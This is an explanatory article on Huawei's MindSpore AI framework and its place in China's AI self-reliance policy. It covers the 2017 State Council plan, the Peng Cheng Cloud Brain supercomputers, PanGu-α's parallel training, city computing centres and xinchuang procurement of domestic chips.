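# Huawei's MindSpore in China's policy of AI self-reliance

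## MindSpore and what the 2017 AI plan asked for

MindSpore is an open-source AI framework, software that developers use to define, train and run neural networks. Huawei, the telecommunications and electronics company based in Shenzhen, first named it publicly in 2018, launched it in August 2019 and published its source code in March 2020. Its main rivals are PyTorch, which began at Facebook (now Meta), and Google's TensorFlow. MindSpore runs on several kinds of processor, but Huawei develops it together with its own Ascend AI chips.

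The Chinese government has treated AI as a matter of national strategy since July 2017, when the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Since then, public bodies have backed computing centres that run on Ascend chips, and the xinchuang purchasing programme has steered government offices towards domestic technology. Whether MindSpore is a product of state planning depends on what a framework does, what the State Council wrote in 2017, and the order of events.

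### How an AI framework works

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. To train the network, a developer runs examples through the formula, measures the error in the answers, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce it. In the early 2000s, developers had to write much of the code for this by hand, including the calculus, according to the *White Paper on AI Framework Development (2022)* from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. Frameworks later automated this work.

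A very small training script shows the steps. Suppose the model has one parameter, w, and predicts w × x. The parameter starts at 2, and the only training example pairs x = 3 with the correct answer 12. The model predicts 6, and the script measures the error with a loss function, L = (wx − 12)², which equals 36.

The developer writes these lines in Python and calls ready-made functions from the framework's programming interface. The framework uses this code to build a computational graph, a map of elementary operations and the data that flows between them. The graph here consists of a multiplication (u = w × x), a subtraction (e = u − 12) and a squaring (L = e²).

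The framework then uses automatic differentiation to work out how the loss responds to a change in w. It has a derivative rule for every elementary operation and multiplies the results together, working backwards through the graph. The loss changes by 2e, or −12, per unit of e; e changes by 1 per unit of u; and u changes by x, or 3, per unit of w. The product is −36, so raising w lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.01, the script sets w to 2 + 0.36 = 2.36. The prediction rises to 7.08 and the loss drops to about 24.2. Further rounds bring w close to 4, where the error is zero. The backward pass needs the values of e and x from the forward pass, and storing them takes memory. Training a large language model repeats the same cycle with billions of parameters.

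Before or during this process, the framework compiles the graph, rearranging the work to suit a particular chip. It may fuse the subtraction and the squaring into one operation, so that the intermediate value doesn't have to be written to memory and read back. For a big model, it also divides the work among many chips. With a static graph, the framework has the entire computation before anything runs, so the compiler can improve more of it. This makes training faster, but debugging is harder. With a dynamic graph, each operation runs as soon as the program reaches it, which is more convenient for the developer but somewhat slower. MindSpore offers both kinds of graph and converts between them, as does TensorFlow 2.0.

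The bottom layer consists of operators, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on one type of chip. Code written for an Nvidia chip will not run on an Ascend chip, so a company that sells AI chips also has to supply a large library of operators for them.

### Two routes to an Ascend chip

Huawei keeps that library in CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks), which does for Ascend roughly what CUDA does for Nvidia's chips. When it presented its AI products, Huawei (2018) described CANN as a library of chip operators with a toolkit for developing more. On its Ascend website, Huawei lists MindSpore under "AI Frameworks", beside adaptations of PyTorch and TensorFlow, and lists CANN separately as the computing architecture.

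The developer writes the small script with MindSpore's functions. MindSpore builds the graph of three operations, adds the backward pass, and can compile the whole graph for Ascend as a single unit. CANN provides the operators, and the chip executes them and returns 2.36 for w.

A developer with an existing PyTorch script can leave most of it unchanged. The developer installs Huawei's adapter, loads it in the script, and sends the data to an Ascend device instead of an Nvidia one. PyTorch still records the operations and differentiates them. The adapter passes the multiplication, the subtraction, the squaring and their derivatives to the matching operators in CANN, and w again comes out as 2.36. The work gets harder when a script uses an operation that has no good counterpart in CANN, because somebody then has to write one.

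MindSpore goes further towards self-reliance than the PyTorch adapter does. Both routes replace the chip and CUDA, but MindSpore also replaces PyTorch, a framework that originated in the United States. Huawei supports both. In October 2023 it joined the PyTorch Foundation, which oversees the framework, as a premier member, and the foundation announced that Huawei would continue optimising PyTorch for Ascend (PyTorch Foundation, 2023). Huawei can therefore sell Ascend chips to customers who don't use MindSpore, though they all still need CANN.

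### The text of the 2017 plan

In its 2017 plan, the State Council called for China's AI to keep pace with the world's advanced level by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, and make the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. DigiChina, a project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, provides the English text in *Full Translation* (2017).

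The 2017 AI plan acknowledged that China lacked major original results in many areas, including core algorithms, high-end chips, and "software and interfaces". It also said that Chinese companies and institutes did not yet have international influence over the wider ecosystem and supply chain. One of its targets for 2020 was visible progress in "foundational software", and a later passage on industry called for operating systems, databases and development tools for AI.

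The 2017 plan comes closest to describing MindSpore in a passage on innovation platforms. It says open-source hardware and software platforms should focus on "unified computing frameworks for knowledge reasoning, probability statistics, depth learning" and other approaches to AI. "Unified" refers to a framework that would span several methods of AI, of which deep learning ("depth learning" in the translation) is only one. Nothing in the sentence requires the framework to be Chinese or the country to settle on a single one, so it is weak evidence that the plan ordered a national rival to TensorFlow. In the next sentence, the plan calls for a chain of platforms that links AI software, hardware and "intelligent clouds", which is closer to Huawei's later products. Elsewhere, the plan says leading companies should build open-source software platforms that smaller firms could use.

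The full text of the State Council's plan does not mention any company or AI framework, including Huawei, Baidu, TensorFlow and PyTorch.

Two of the plan's four basic principles are relevant to how such a framework was meant to be developed. Under "Market-Dominant", the State Council gave companies the main role in choosing technical directions and setting product standards, and left planning, policy support and regulation to government. Under "Open-Source and Open", it endorsed open-source sharing and active participation in global AI research. The same paragraph covers sharing technology between civilian and military users, so openness had a domestic strategic purpose from the start. Still, the State Council invited foreign AI companies to set up research centres in China and encouraged Chinese companies to buy firms abroad. The word "indigenous" appears in the translation, but in a passage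 about self-driving vehicles.

### Huawei's strategy, the Entity List and the ministry's title

The science ministry began carrying out the platform idea in November 2017, when it endorsed four companies to run "open innovation platforms": Baidu for autonomous driving, Alibaba for smart cities, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. SenseTime, a computer-vision company, joined them in 2018, according to DigiChina's *Drafting China’s National AI Team for Governance* (2019), but Huawei was not yet on the list.

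On 10 October 2018, Huawei's rotating chairman Eric Xu announced an AI strategy and what the company called a "full-stack" portfolio at its annual conference in Shanghai. The portfolio included the Ascend chips, CANN, a set of cloud services, and MindSpore, then described as a "unified training and inference framework" for devices, local equipment and the cloud.

Seven months later, in May 2019, the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to listed organisations. Barrett (2019) reported in *Huawei Launches New A.I. Chip As Company Enters ‘Battle Mode’ To Survive* that soon afterwards the contract manufacturer Flex cut production for Huawei, Huawei cancelled a laptop launch because it could not be sure of parts, and Google said it would stop providing some Android services. Washington granted two 90-day reprieves, but added 46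 Huawei subsidiaries to the list with the second.

Huawei launched the Ascend 910 and MindSpore together on 23 August 2019. "Everything is moving forward according to plan," Huawei (2019) quoted Xu as saying, referring to Huawei's own plan from the previous October. Xu promised to open MindSpore's source code in the first quarter of 2020. He told journalists the same day that the company did not expect to come off the Entity List. He said two American makers of chip-design software, Synopsys and Cadence, could no longer work with Huawei, though there would "always be alternative companies".

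Six days after the launch, the science ministry picked ten more companies to run open platforms and gave Huawei the one for basic hardware and software, according to Jin's *Huawei, Xiaomi and Other Chinese Firms to Give Public Access* (2019). The press called the chosen firms a "national team".

Platform status brought a company more duties than money. The *Guidance on National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Open Innovation Platform Construction* (2019), issued by China's Ministry of Science and Technology on 1 August, allowed in principle one platform for each sub-field of AI. An applicant had to be a leader in its field and commit its own funds, staff and infrastructure for the long run. It also had to offer outsiders open interfaces, model libraries and test data, and help small companies build on them. A panel of experts examined each application. Chosen companies had to report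 to the ministry every year, and the ministry could close a platform if its operator failed in its duties or if the platform harmed society.

In return, the ministry promised active support and told provincial science departments to promote the platforms' technology and provide helpful policies. DigiChina saw the scheme as more about wider participation by smaller companies than preferred access for a few, but it noted that official support did imply access to space for Baidu to test its vehicles, public medical data for Tencent, and the court system for iFlytek. DigiChina listed no equivalent for Huawei, which worked on the layer beneath such applications. Huawei gained official standing as a supplier of that layer in 2019, just as American suppliers were withdrawing.

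On 28 March 2020 Huawei published MindSpore's code on Gitee, a Chinese site for hosting software. Huawei's *MindSpore Officially Goes Open Source* (2020) presents the release as completing the portfolio the company had announced in 2018.

### What brought MindSpore about

Huawei publicly named MindSpore as part of its strategy in October 2018. That was before the company was added to the US Entity List and more than ten months before the ministry awarded its title, so neither event can explain MindSpore's origin.

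The State Council's 2017 plan came almost fifteen months before Huawei's 2018 announcement, early enough to have influenced it, and the plan's chain of software, hardware and clouds resembles Huawei's stack. The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because a company entering the AI chip business would want the same stack for its own reasons. A chip without operators and a framework is very hard to sell. Baidu had released its framework, PaddlePaddle, in 2016, a year before the plan. DigiChina concluded that the open platforms in general "would likely have taken place regardless of central planning". In the 2018 announcement, Huawei explained its strategy by the cost of computing power and the needs of customers. It did not mention the plan, but that omission is also weak evidence, since the company was addressing an international audience. Xu did single out businesses and governments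 as buyers of Huawei's AI cloud services, and the plan gave any Chinese supplier good reason to expect government demand.

Sanctions more plausibly explain what Huawei did with MindSpore afterwards. Three months after being put on the Entity List, Huawei promised to open the code by a set date. The trade site Techzine reported in 2020 that experts saw the loss of Google's Android as one reason for Huawei to seek a strong position in open-source AI. But PyTorch and TensorFlow are open source under permissive licences, and export controls cannot at present reach them, as the Berlin think tank MERICS points out in *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*. Huawei had lost access to chip-design tools, but not to any framework. Yet Android's core code is open source too, and Google's withdrawal of services still hurt Huawei. After that experience, Huawei might well have wanted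 a framework whose direction it controlled. Opening the code was also ordinary practice, since Google, Facebook and Baidu had all done the same with their frameworks.

Corporate strategy best explains why Huawei built MindSpore, and sanctions explain much of the project's later urgency. The 2017 plan made conditions more favourable, but there is no sign that Huawei started the project because of it.

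### Frameworks as operating systems

By 2022 CAICT, a state think tank, was making a more ambitious case for frameworks than the State Council had made in 2017. Its white paper called them "the operating systems for the intelligent economy era". It compared them to the operating systems of personal computers and phones, which connect hardware to applications and give whoever controls them power over everything built around them. Over time, particular operating systems became closely tied to particular chips: Windows to Intel, and Android and Apple's iOS to ARM. CAICT expected pairs of frameworks and AI chips to set the AI industry's technical direction in a similar way. On this view, a country that relied on foreign frameworks would be building its AI industry on technology that others controlled.

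CAICT recommended that framework developers work with the new city computing centres, where MindSpore was becoming the main choice. It also recommended that universities teach the leading frameworks and that government bodies buy AI infrastructure services to widen the frameworks' reach. It wanted Chinese companies and universities to participate more in international open-source communities.

The analogy with Windows only partly holds. Windows kept its position because programs written for it would not run elsewhere, whereas a PyTorch script can move from an Nvidia chip to an Ascend with an adapter. CUDA, the Nvidia software one layer below the framework, ties users to a chip more tightly. MERICS attributes part of Nvidia's advantage to CUDA, because developers have written most AI models with it and switching is costly. CUDA is therefore a better candidate for the comparison with Windows,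 and Huawei's alternative to it is CANN.

CAICT's own technical advice is also in tension with its analogy to Windows and Intel. CAICT urged framework developers to adopt standard interfaces that would let any chipmaker connect its hardware without changing the framework's core code. This would save Chinese chipmakers a great deal of work, but it would also loosen the pairing of framework and chip on which the analogy depends.

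### From "open-source and open" to "independent and controllable"

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body after its Standing Committee, held its first study session on AI since 2018, as the introduction to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) notes. Xi Jinping told the members that China still had weaknesses in basic theory and key technologies. In the official Chinese account, *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十次集体学习时强调*, Xi called for a concentrated effort on high-end chips and basic software to build an "independent and controllable" (自主可控) system of basic AI software and hardware whose parts work together. He wanted companies to lead innovation, as the State Council had in 2017, and named government procurement among the policy tools to use.

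"Basic software" can include operating systems and databases as well as frameworks. The certificate Huawei received in 2019 was for a "basic software and hardware platform" (基础软硬件平台), according to Huanqiu's *世界人工智能大会在即,探秘中国超火的人工智能平台“昇腾”的生态进展*, a promotional article about Ascend. In 2025 Xi used almost the same words for the system China needed, but he put "independent and controllable" in front of them, whereas in 2019 they had appeared under the heading of "open innovation".

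MERICS considers the emphasis on sovereignty fairly recent and ties it to American export controls, noting that international cooperation was still a goal in earlier official documents. Xi also supported cooperation on AI at the session, including helping poorer countries build up their technology, according to the summary in CSIS's *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十次集体学习时强调 坚持自立自强 突出应用导向 推动人工智能健康有序发展*. In the 2017 plan, however, the State Council had hoped for a different kind of cooperation, one that would draw foreign laboratories and researchers into China.

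The government has concentrated its funding on chips and, according to MERICS, largely left domestic frameworks to big technology companies. In 2024 it announced a third phase of its main semiconductor fund, worth 340 billion yuan. The "AI+ Initiative" in its work reports of 2024 and 2025 emphasises applications, promoting the use of AI in manufacturing, medicine and other sectors. Huawei, meanwhile, has kept tying MindSpore to its own hardware. Cui reports in *昇思MindSpore AI框架下载量超1300万* that, at a summit in Hangzhou in December 2025, the company presented MindSpore as a framework made for "supernodes", groups of chips linked so closely that they work as one computer.

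## Peng Cheng Cloud Brain II and the city computing centres

In its 2017 plan, the State Council called for AI supercomputing centres. One of the first large machines of this kind was Peng Cheng Cloud Brain II in Shenzhen, Huawei's home city. Researchers used MindSpore on it to train a language model with about 200 billion parameters. The machine is part of the research programme of Peng Cheng Laboratory, which Caixin's *State-Backed Lab Picks Huawei Chip to Power Mega AI Computer in China* (2023) describes as government-backed.

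Peng Cheng Laboratory and Huawei launched the first phase of Cloud Brain II on 29 November 2019, three months after Huawei introduced the Ascend 910 and MindSpore. It offered 100 petaFLOPS (one petaFLOPS is a thousand trillion arithmetic operations a second), with 1,000 planned for the following year, according to Global Times' *Huawei and PCL jointly push AI one step further* (2019), which quotes only Huawei executives. In September 2020 the project moved into an industrial park in Nanshan district. Shenzhen Daily's *Cloud Brain II to start computing test* (2020) reported that the laboratory would install four of Huawei's Atlas 900 clusters there, which combine Ascend chips with Huawei's general-purpose Kunpeng processors, and begin tests in October. Neither article states the project's cost or how the partners shared it.

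The laboratory's director, Gao Wen, described the finished machine in slides for AI for Good, a programme of the United Nations' telecommunications agency. It had 4,096 Ascend 910 chips, each capable of 256 teraFLOPS (trillion operations a second) at half precision, which uses 16-bit numbers. The total is 1,048,576 teraFLOPS, or about 1,050 petaFLOPS. By the same arithmetic, the first phase needed only about 390 chips. These are peak figures, which a machine would reach only if no chip had to wait for data. Shenzhen Daily compared the target with the "exascale" supercomputers that the United States, Japan and the European Union were planning, but supercomputer rankings normally count operations on 64-bit numbers, which are much more demanding.

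In standard test results from June 2021, 1,024 Ascend 910s trained an image classifier in 0.65 minutes, against 0.58 minutes for the same number of Nvidia A100s, according to Gao's slides. The A100's peak speed is about 22 percent higher, so the Ascend machine used a slightly larger share of its theoretical speed. The classifier was a small, well-understood model, however, and a language model too big for any single chip was a harder test of the software.

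Gao tied Cloud Brain II to two national programmes: the science ministry's open innovation platforms for AI, and the major science facilities that the state planning agency was to support under the 14th Five-Year Plan (2021–2025). Shenzhen Daily also counted the laboratory among the ministry's first open platforms, but companies ran all of the first four. The five-year plan's list included the machine's successor, Cloud Brain III, instead. Gao also gave local reasons for Cloud Brain II, including Shenzhen's demand for AI applications.

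### Splitting PanGu-α across 2,048 chips

Huawei and Peng Cheng Laboratory jointly developed PanGu-α, a Chinese-language model. *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) describes three versions, the largest with 207 billion parameters in 64 layers. Storing those parameters alone took about 750 gigabytes, while an AI chip of the time had 30 to 40 gigabytes of memory. Training required several times more memory because the machine also had to hold the derivatives and other working values.

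MindSpore's Auto-parallel module combined five techniques to make the model fit and keep the chips busy:

- **Data parallelism** gives different examples to different copies of the model. The copies combine their derivatives before adjusting the parameters, so they all stay identical.
- **Pipeline parallelism** places successive layers on different chips, which pass their results along like stations on an assembly line.
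- **Operator-level parallelism** cuts up a single operation, such as one large matrix multiplication, and shares it among several chips.
- **Optimizer parallelism** divides up the optimizer, the part of the program that turns derivatives into adjustments. With data parallelism alone, every copy of the model would repeat this work and store the same running averages.
- **Rematerialization** discards some results of the forward pass and computes them again when the backward pass needs them. In the small script described earlier, this would mean recalculating e instead of storing it. It saves memory at the cost of extra arithmetic, and is not strictly a way of dividing work.

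Operator-level parallelism, the least intuitive of these, splits a single operation across chips. Suppose the input (3, 1) is multiplied by a matrix of weights with (2, 5) in its first row and (4, 1) in its second. The product is (3×2 + 1×4, 3×5 + 1×1), or (10, 16). If one chip holds the left column of weights and another the right, the first computes 10 and the second 16, and the two results only need to be placed side by side. If each chip holds a row instead, the first computes (6, 15) and the second (4, 1), and the chips must exchange these results and add them to get the product. A framework has to track how the matrix was split and insert the exchange where one is needed.

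PanGu-α's developers split its 64 layers into 16 pipeline stages of four layers each. Within each stage, they divided the main weight matrices into 8 slices and the input data into 16. This produced 16 × 8 × 16 = 2,048 pieces of work, one for each chip.

The layout also took account of connection speeds, which are fastest between chips in the same server, slower between servers in the same rack, and slowest between racks. Operator-level parallelism needs the most urgent communication, so Zeng and colleagues kept it inside a server. They ran the pipeline between servers in a rack and used data parallelism between racks, where much of the communication could overlap with other work. One complete copy of the model therefore occupied 16 × 8 = 128 chips. With 30 to 40 gigabytes each, those chips had roughly 4 to 5 terabytes of memory in total, which is consistent with CAICT's statement that training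 the model required nearly 4 terabytes.

CAICT also credited MindSpore with a "fully automatic parallel training method", but in 2021 the software automated only part of the work. Developers still chose the strategy, marking operations in the script with the number of slices they wanted and assigning layers to stages. MindSpore then worked out which messages the chips had to exchange and added them to the computational graph. This spared developers a lot of error-prone code and let them keep a script close to the one they would write for a single chip. Zeng and colleagues listed as future work an algorithm that would search for the best combination across all the techniques.

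CAICT's number of chips is also too high. It said the training used 4,096 chips, but Zeng and colleagues used 2,048 in the first phase and 1,024 in the second, freeing the rest for other experiments. When they reduced the number of chips, they also halved the batch, the number of text sequences processed between adjustments to the model. CAICT most likely gave the size of the whole machine. Gao's slides mention "4K chips" when describing Cloud Brain II as a platform for training language models, and a reader could mistake that for the number used on PanGu-α. The paper is the better source because its authors ran the training.

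Even at the smaller figure, the run showed that MindSpore and Ascend could handle a model of this scale, less than a year after OpenAI published GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. The run was weaker evidence of the model's quality. Zeng and colleagues found that the model's error was still falling when training stopped and considered it under-trained, and they tested learning from a few examples on the two smaller versions.

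### Baidu's framework on the same machine

In 2021 Baidu also trained a large language model at the laboratory, using its own framework, PaddlePaddle, a competitor to MindSpore. The model, ERNIE 3.0 Titan, had 260 billion parameters, more than PanGu-α. *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes training it on both Peng Cheng's Ascend 910s and Baidu's own Nvidia V100s. The largest configuration listed in the paper used 1,920 Ascend chips, or 47 percent of Cloud Brain II.

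The site was therefore not tied to MindSpore. Like MindSpore, Baidu's PaddlePaddle could divide a model of this size, using its own combination of data, pipeline, operator-level and optimizer parallelism. Both projects still depended on CANN. Baidu's engineers reached the chips through the Ascend Computing Language, a programming interface in CANN, and bypassed Huawei's graph compiler.

Using a framework other than MindSpore took a good deal of work. Sun and colleagues had to connect PaddlePaddle to Ascend software that was still changing quickly. They found that the chips were strong at half-precision arithmetic but slow at small operations and inputs of varying size, both common in language models. They made the input sizes constant and moved layers between pipeline stages to even out the load. The rebalanced version used 22 percent more chips than the default and ran more than twice as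 fast. MindSpore's advantage at Cloud Brain II was that Huawei could do much of this tuning itself. Baidu could also do it, but few smaller users would have had enough engineers for the work.

The laboratory nonetheless put considerable effort into MindSpore. In the first half of 2021 it hosted campaigns in which developers came to Shenzhen to convert existing models to the framework, tune them on Cloud Brain II and submit them for inspection. According to Gao, three rounds produced more than 70 models, over 60 percent of the converted models in MindSpore's public library. Most developers start from a model somebody else has written, so a new framework needs such a library to be usable, and a public laboratory was paying part of the cost of building Huawei's.

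In April 2022 the laboratory and Huawei's MindSpore team strengthened their partnership by setting up a joint research group, which MindSpore announced in *Peng Cheng Laboratory and Huawei Set Up a Joint Scientific Research Team* (2022). Tian Yonghong, who led the laboratory's Cloud Brain research centre, said the group would analyse and optimise Ascend clusters, using Cloud Brain II as its basis. Its work could then be useful to every city that bought a smaller machine.

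### What a city bought

By early 2022 a number of cities had done so. In its white paper that February, CAICT wrote that the centres led by large and medium-sized cities were concentrating on "high-quality AI frameworks such as MindSpore". It was describing the centres' work, and did not require them to use MindSpore or rule out other frameworks. But CAICT's advice that public bodies buy AI infrastructure services shows how a centre could promote MindSpore without anyone ordering its use. A hospital or factory that rented computing power from the city would get Ascend chips, staff who knew MindSpore, and ready-made models written in it.

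Xi'an, in north-western China, is an early example. In March 2021 the city's Yanta district agreed with Huawei to build a centre of 300 petaFLOPS, equal to the peak performance of about 1,170 Ascend 910s. It took 100 days to build, and Lü Dongguo, a deputy head of the district, called it the second-largest in the country. Lü described it as part of a plan to make big data and AI the first of Yanta's six priority industries, and offered its services to local companies and universities. These details come from *MSG企业行* (2021), MindSpore's account of a promotional event in the city that November. The account does not give the centre's cost or legal owner.

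Besides supplying equipment, Huawei had its staff at the event present the whole Ascend range and MindSpore to local companies. One of them, Xiangxun Technology, said it was moving all its existing deep-learning models to MindSpore to gain control over the full stack. The centre therefore also gave Huawei a way to find customers and persuade them to switch frameworks.

At the same event, the Huawei engineer Jiang Yikun said that MindSpore's usage exceeded 80 percent at the Peng Cheng, Wuhan and Xi'an centres. It is unclear what this measured, though it could be the share of users, jobs or computing time. A share of computing time would be hard to reconcile with Baidu's model, because a run on 1,920 chips would have left MindSpore with at most 53 percent of Cloud Brain II while it lasted. The figure is plausible as a share of projects, or as an average over a long period. It comes from Huawei,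 which equipped the sites and trained their users, so it can't be taken as a measure of what developers would choose elsewhere.

By 2023, Guangzhou's centre offered low-cost computing, help for start-ups, joint research and training courses. In August it signed an agreement with the Sixth Affiliated Hospital of Sun Yat-sen University and two companies to build a database on the spread of bowel cancer, which they hoped to use for medical AI. They signed it at a business event that the centre and the MindSpore community organised under the guidance of the city's industry and science bureaus, according to MindSpore's *紧抓大湾区AI发展新机遇，昇思开发者创享日·MSG企业行暨广州人工智能公共算力中心企业对接会圆满成功* (2023). More than 250 company representatives came, and the bureaus' involvement lent official authority to an event at which Huawei promoted its own framework.

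Ding Cheng, the head of Huawei's MindSpore business, said that more than 25 city centres had supported the training of over 20 Chinese large models. On 8 July 2026 the Cloud Brain project won a first prize in the National Science and Technology Progress Award, which Peng Cheng Laboratory shared with Huawei, Peking University, Tsinghua University and others. *国产智算系统研制取得重大创新* (*Shenzhen Special Zone Daily*, 2026) credited the project with leading the construction of 25 centres, including those in Beijing and Wuhan. It also linked the project to more than ten Ascend clusters of 10,000 chips each, built by companies such as iFlytek and China Mobile, and to shipments of over a million domestic chips.

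The newspaper was reporting on an award to its own city, and a laboratory's example is only one reason why a telecoms company might buy Ascends; American export controls are another. In its account of the prize, the newspaper praised the Ascend chips by name and mentioned a "full-chain" software stack, but did not mention MindSpore. This suggests that by 2026 the domestic machine was the achievement to celebrate, whichever framework people ran on it.

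### Idle machines and computing vouchers

The argument for public centres is that they let a university or small company that can't afford a thousand AI chips rent them for a few weeks. The centres also gave Huawei early, predictable orders when private companies could still choose Nvidia. Those orders put Huawei's new chips and software to real use, which is how engineers find faults in them.

The case against the city centres is that local governments may build them for prestige, or because other cities are building, and worry about users later. MERICS wrote in 2025 that enthusiasm for large language models among companies and local governments had led to wasteful investment, with up to 80 percent of newly built computing resources unused. MERICS took this estimate from another source and did not explain how it was measured. The figure is an upper limit for new capacity only, includes commercial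 data centres, and does not separate Ascend from Nvidia machines. It is good evidence that China overbuilt, but it doesn't show how busy the centres in Xi'an or Guangzhou were.

Idle capacity would make the centres less valuable to MindSpore in particular. Huawei earns revenue from selling a cluster even if the chips go unused, but MindSpore gains developers, converted models and bug reports only when people write programs with it. MindSpore could account for a high share of the centres' work, such as 80 percent, even if they did very little work overall.

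Local governments have tried to raise demand with computing vouchers, which reimburse start-ups for part of the cost of buying or renting computing power, usually 20 to 50 percent according to MERICS. Shenzhen had the most generous scheme, worth up to 500 million yuan a year across all recipients. The vouchers address price, which is one cause of empty data centres, but do less about the other, which is the engineers' time a start-up would need to move a working PyTorch program off Nvidia chips. As MERICS describes them, the vouchers pay for computing, so a company can use one without using MindSpore.

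### Cloud Brain III

In November 2023 Gao announced that Shenzhen's next system, Cloud Brain III, would use Huawei's new Ascend 910C and have up to 16,000 petaFLOPS, about fifteen times the peak of Cloud Brain II. Caixin reported that Gao expected it to be "probably" the world's largest AI computing platform.

Peng Cheng Cloud Brain III was still unfinished in mid-2026. That June it came first in the IO500, an international ranking of storage systems, with a score of 603,334. Cailianshe's *深圳“鹏城云脑Ⅲ”存储性能登全球榜首* (2026) noted that it was the only facility in Shenzhen on the 14th Five-Year Plan's list of major national science infrastructure. The IO500 measures how fast a system can read and write files, which is useful for feeding data to thousands of chips and saving their progress, but it does not test how well they train a model.

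In mid-October 2026 the laboratory put 10,000 petaFLOPS into trial operation, nearly two-thirds of the planned total, while construction continued. 睿思网's *鹏城云脑Ⅲ”10000P国产算力上线试运行* (2026) described a domestic "supernode" design intended for training Chinese models and for scientific research, and said the machine would become a core node of a national computing network. If that network lets users elsewhere send work to Shenzhen, it could help fill the new capacity, but Cloud Brain III would also compete with the smaller city centres for customers.

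## Xinchuang and the state's purchase of domestic AI technology

Cities decided project by project whether to build Ascend centres, but government offices and state-owned companies buy technology under a standing programme, xinchuang, which reaches far more customers than the centres do. The programme has included AI chips since late 2025. Whether that helps MindSpore depends on what the purchasing lists cover and what software comes with the chips.

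Xinchuang (信创) is short for the Chinese phrase "information technology application innovation". The name comes from a working committee that companies and public institutions founded on 4 March 2016, according to EO Intelligence's industry survey *2020信创发展研究报告及60强企业* (2020). The committee is nominally a non-profit association. By 2021 it was vetting suppliers for banks, government data centres and other sensitive customers, as Taipei Times (2021) reported, and it excluded any company more than 25 percent foreign-owned. Alibaba and Tencent avoided the limit by applying through subsidiaries incorporated in China.

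The committee was already three years old when Washington added Huawei to the US Entity List, so the listing can't have started the xinchuang programme, though it may well explain the later pace. The research firm iResearch called the Entity List the "direct catalyst" of the xinchuang industry. TechCentral's *China orders foreign tech removed from government offices* (December 2019) carried an estimate that Beijing would replace as many as 20 million government computers within three years.

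### Who has to switch, and by when

Chinese analysts sum up the order of adoption as "2+8+N". The 2 are the Communist Party and the government, though iResearch also put the military in this group. The 8, according to the technology site BestHub, are finance, telecoms, oil, electricity, transport, aerospace, hospitals and education. N is every other industry.

The rules are strictest for government agencies. Under purchasing standards that the finance and industry ministries issued in December 2023, agencies above the township level must give priority to "safe and reliable" Chinese processors and operating systems, the business site Verdict reported. An agency can still buy a computer with an Intel chip and Windows, but it must register and explain the purchase.

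The best-known order to state-owned companies is Document 79, issued in September 2022 by the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), the agency that oversees them. Lin (2024), in *China Intensifies Push to ‘Delete America’ From Its Technology*, reported that state firms in finance, energy and other sectors had to replace foreign software in their IT systems by 2027 and provide quarterly progress updates. The order covered software for email, personnel and business management. Lin's sources said senior officials and executives could read the order but not copy it.

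The public version, SASAC's *Notice on the Initiative to Launch Value Creation Benchmarking Against World-Class Enterprises* (2022), is numbered 79 but deals with profitability, management and innovation, and does not mention removing foreign software. It also refers to the 20th Party Congress, which opened in mid-October 2022, some weeks after the notice's supposed date. SASAC may have revised the text before publishing it, or two documents may share a number. The 2027 deadline therefore rests on press reports, although Chinese brokers treat it as real. The analyst 陈 (2025) wrote that domestic databases and operating systems were still far from the target of complete replacement by 2027.

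### How a certificate becomes a purchase

Two state bodies, one for IT security and one for the protection of secrets, assess the products that manufacturers submit for Anke certification and publish the names of those that pass. Purchasing officers use this list to write tenders that favour or require certified products.

A draft official standard for government purchases of operating systems, *操作系统政府采购需求标准（征求意见稿）*, requires the buyer to copy every requirement marked with an asterisk into the tender and lets the buyer choose among the others. One of the mandatory requirements is support for several processor architectures, including the Chinese designs LoongArch and SW64. Bidders normally only have to promise compliance, and the buyer checks the product on delivery.

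In a 2018 tender, the customs office in Ningbo, an eastern port city, asked for servers with Intel processors, preferably from brands such as Dell. Five years later, Lin found, it asked for Chinese servers with Huawei chips.

### Two lists of AI chips

Until late 2025, officials urged public bodies to support domestic AI chips but gave them no written instructions. That December, Wu (2025) reported in the *Financial Times* that the industry ministry had added AI processors from Chinese groups, including Huawei and the Beijing-based chip designer Cambricon, to its list of approved suppliers. The ministry had not published the list, but several agencies and state-owned companies had received it, according to two people familiar with the matter.

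Tom's Hardware's *China starts list of government-approved AI hardware suppliers* narrowed this to "only" Cambricon and Huawei. Wu's wording does not support "only", and Stratfor's *China* (2025) summarised the same report as also covering "other Chinese companies".

On 26 May 2026 the two evaluation centres published Anke results with a new category, AI training and inference chips. According to *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List* (Li, 2026), nine products from seven makers passed: Huawei's Ascend 310 and 910, two chips from Alibaba, and one each from Biren, Hygon, Iluvatar CoreX, MetaX and Moore Threads. The certificates last three years. All nine are at Level I, and the centres had announced no AI chip at a higher level, according to DIGITIMES's *China clears 9 domestic AI chips for state procurement*. Both articles call the larger Huawei chip only "Ascend 910", so it is unclear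 whether the certificate covers its successors, the 910B and 910C.

Cambricon did not appear in the Anke results. The ministry's list and the Anke results come from different bodies, and approval on one doesn't carry over to the other. According to Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list*, an unnamed source told the *South China Morning Post* that makers can decide whether to submit a chip for the Anke test. Cambricon may never have applied, or it may have failed, since the centres list only the products that pass. The full December list is not public, and some of the seven makers may already have been on it, so the number of approved makers did not necessarily rise from two to seven in five months.

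### Foreign chips and cheap electricity

In autumn 2025 regulators told new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips, according to two sources quoted in a Reuters report that The Jakarta Post published as *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025). Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, while regulators would decide case by case on projects further along. One private company suspended a project in the north-west before breaking ground, because it had planned to use Nvidia chips.

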